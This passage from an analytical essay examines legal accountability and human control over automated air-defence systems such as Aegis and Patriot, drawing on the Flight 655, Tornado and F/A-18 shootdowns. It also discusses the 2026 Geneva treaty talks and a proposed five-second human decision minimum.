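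These rules protect civilians and do not cover a force's own aircrew. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Gettysburg shootdown were therefore matters for military discipline and the rules of engagement. The people aboard Flight 655 were civilians, so the legal question is whether the ship's crew did what was feasible to identify the aircraft, given what they knew and the few minutes they had.

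Feasibility depends on time, so an operator with ten seconds is legally expected to check less than an officer with a week. The preparation of an automatic rule is therefore legally important, because a captain drafting one has time to look up airline routes and timetables, watch the local traffic and ask what a late departure would look like on radar. If the system then destroyed an airliner under an Auto-Special rule, investigators could reasonably ask about those checks, even if nobody could have stopped the missile after launch.

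The captain would be the obvious person to hold responsible for such a shot. The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war. But a war crime generally requires intent or, in some courts, recklessness, and an honest mistake made with a carefully prepared rule would probably involve neither.

Responsibility is more divided with Patriot because its engineers, not its crews, wrote the classification criteria. Several people can therefore contribute to a wrongful death without any of them committing a crime. Just Security describes a similar difficulty with drones. In its example, a commander approves an attack on a tank formation, the tanks scatter, and the drones hunt them individually. It is unclear whether the commander would be responsible for an unlawful strike during that hunt.

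A state can be held to account for an error even when no individual is. In 1996 the United States settled a case that Iran had brought before the International Court of Justice over Flight 655. It agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed, without admitting liability. Victims' families had also sued the US government and the companies that built Aegis, but an American appeals court dismissed their case in 1992. It held that the government's immunity for wartime combat also ruled out claims against the manufacturers. As a result, no court decided whether the ship's displays were defective.

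### Has air defence lowered the accepted standard?

Many governments and campaigners want to require "meaningful human control" over weapons, another phrase with no agreed definition. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that air defence has already weakened such control. As militaries automated more of the work, operators were left supervising systems they often could not understand, with too little information and time to question a target. Governments bought the systems, used them and treated them as normal, rarely debating the change in principle. Bode and Watts think this practice has shaped what states now regard as acceptable.

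The Tornado shootdown supports much of this argument, since the Patriot crew had too little information and time to question the classification. The American exemption for defensive systems also fits, since it turns an existing practice into a category that needs no senior review.

The claim that human control has steadily declined fits these two systems less well. Patriot had its automatic mode when the Army first fielded it, and after 2003 the Army added more human oversight to the firing process. The largest loss of control seems to have come with the original design. Widespread use also does not prove that states think a practice is right. Some may tolerate automatic missile defence because they see no alternative, while opposing the same automation in a weapon that seeks out vehicles or people.

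Work defends the American record on roughly those grounds. Work argues that the United States has used autonomous weapons only in "rigidly prescribed situations" and cancelled one that might have searched too wide an area for too long. Aegis and Patriot need automatic modes because a large raid could overwhelm their crews. Work also suggests that better automated data processing might have prevented the Vincennes shootdown. This is less convincing, because the ship's computers already had the aircraft's correct height and the crew failed to use it.

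Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and to restrict the rest. The restrictions would limit the type of target and the area, duration and scale of use, confine the weapons to situations without civilians, and require a person who can intervene in time. An Auto-Special rule against sea-skimming missiles could probably meet these conditions in an empty stretch of ocean, but probably not beneath the airway from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, although a ship there might need it just as much.

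Another objection to using air defence as a precedent is that Aegis and Patriot follow fixed rules. ARI points out that engineers can trace an error in those rules, whereas a machine-learning system may fail unpredictably in conditions unlike its training. Decades of experience with Aegis and Patriot are therefore little guide to the safety of machine-learning systems. The distinction is sound, but traceable rules help investigators more than crews. Patriot's rules were traceable in 2003, yet its operators could not tell that the system had misidentified a Tornado aircraft as a missile.

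### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that make decisions by consensus. In 2019 they agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. From 2024, an expert group worked on the elements of a possible new agreement. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, reported that a delegation at one of the expert group's discussions in early 2026 called for a ban on systems that do not allow meaningful human control. Such a ban might or might not cover Auto-Special, depending on whether a few seconds of supervision counts as meaningful control.

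The group's chair told a United Nations committee that it had adopted its final report on 4 September. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from its draft text, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026). Over 100 states wanted new law, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty within a year, according to *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian report. Russia has long argued that existing law is sufficient, and the United States has preferred non-binding guidance.

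At the decisive conference, which ended early on 21 November, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the failure to secure a treaty mandate to Russian and American opposition. The outcome places no new limit on Aegis or Patriot, and any party can still block a binding text later.

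### Would a five-second minimum help?

In 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement, and it would not apply to time-critical defensive systems.

According to ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the figure comes partly from studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers could not form even a minimal understanding of the road. More time improved their understanding, but the gains diminished after about seven seconds. A driver can learn most of what matters by looking through the windscreen, but an air defence operator may need a fact that is not on the screen, such as whether a friendly jet is returning late. Finding out by radio can easily take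 longer than five seconds.

A compulsory five-second pause would also take a large share of the time in some engagements. The captain of USS Mason had 9 to 15 seconds to decide about a ballistic missile, so the pause could take a third to more than half of that time. In five seconds, a cruise missile at 300 metres per second travels 1.5 kilometres, and a Scud at 2,000 metres per second travels 10 kilometres. Separate pauses would add up in a large raid, as would separate requests for permission from headquarters. If the pauses all ran at once, one operator facing 20 missiles would have a quarter of a second for each on average.

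ARI's exemptions are meant to avoid these problems, and they cover "other inbound intercepts" as well as systems that shoot down rockets and shells. That would presumably include Aegis and Patriot when they fire at missiles. But in most of the documented errors, the crew or the computer believed the friendly aircraft was a missile:

| Shootdown | Supposed target | Time to decide | Would the minimum apply? |
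|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 655, 1988 | Fighter | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | Possibly, but the crew had far longer |
| Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | A minute, or under 10 seconds | Probably exempt |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile | Almost none once the launchers were ready | Probably exempt |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Cruise missiles | Not public | Probably exempt |

The minimum would have changed little in any of these cases. ARI acknowledges that five seconds might not have saved the Tornado, and uses the case to show how quickly supervision can fail. A pause would have been most likely to help in the case of the F/A-18. If the console had counted down five seconds to launch, the crew might have realised that an order to get ready was about to fire two missiles. But the exemption would have removed the countdown, because the computer had classified the aircraft as a ballistic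 missile.

Congress could narrow the exemption by basing it on an object's measured flight instead of the computer's classification. An object moving at 2,000 metres per second cannot be a friendly fighter, so a system could fire at it without waiting. If a fighter could fly the same way as the object, the system would have to wait the five seconds unless a commander had waived them. The wait would have applied to the Tornado. The system could still have fired without waiting at a false track with a missile's speed, or at a real fighter whose speed the radar had measured wrongly.
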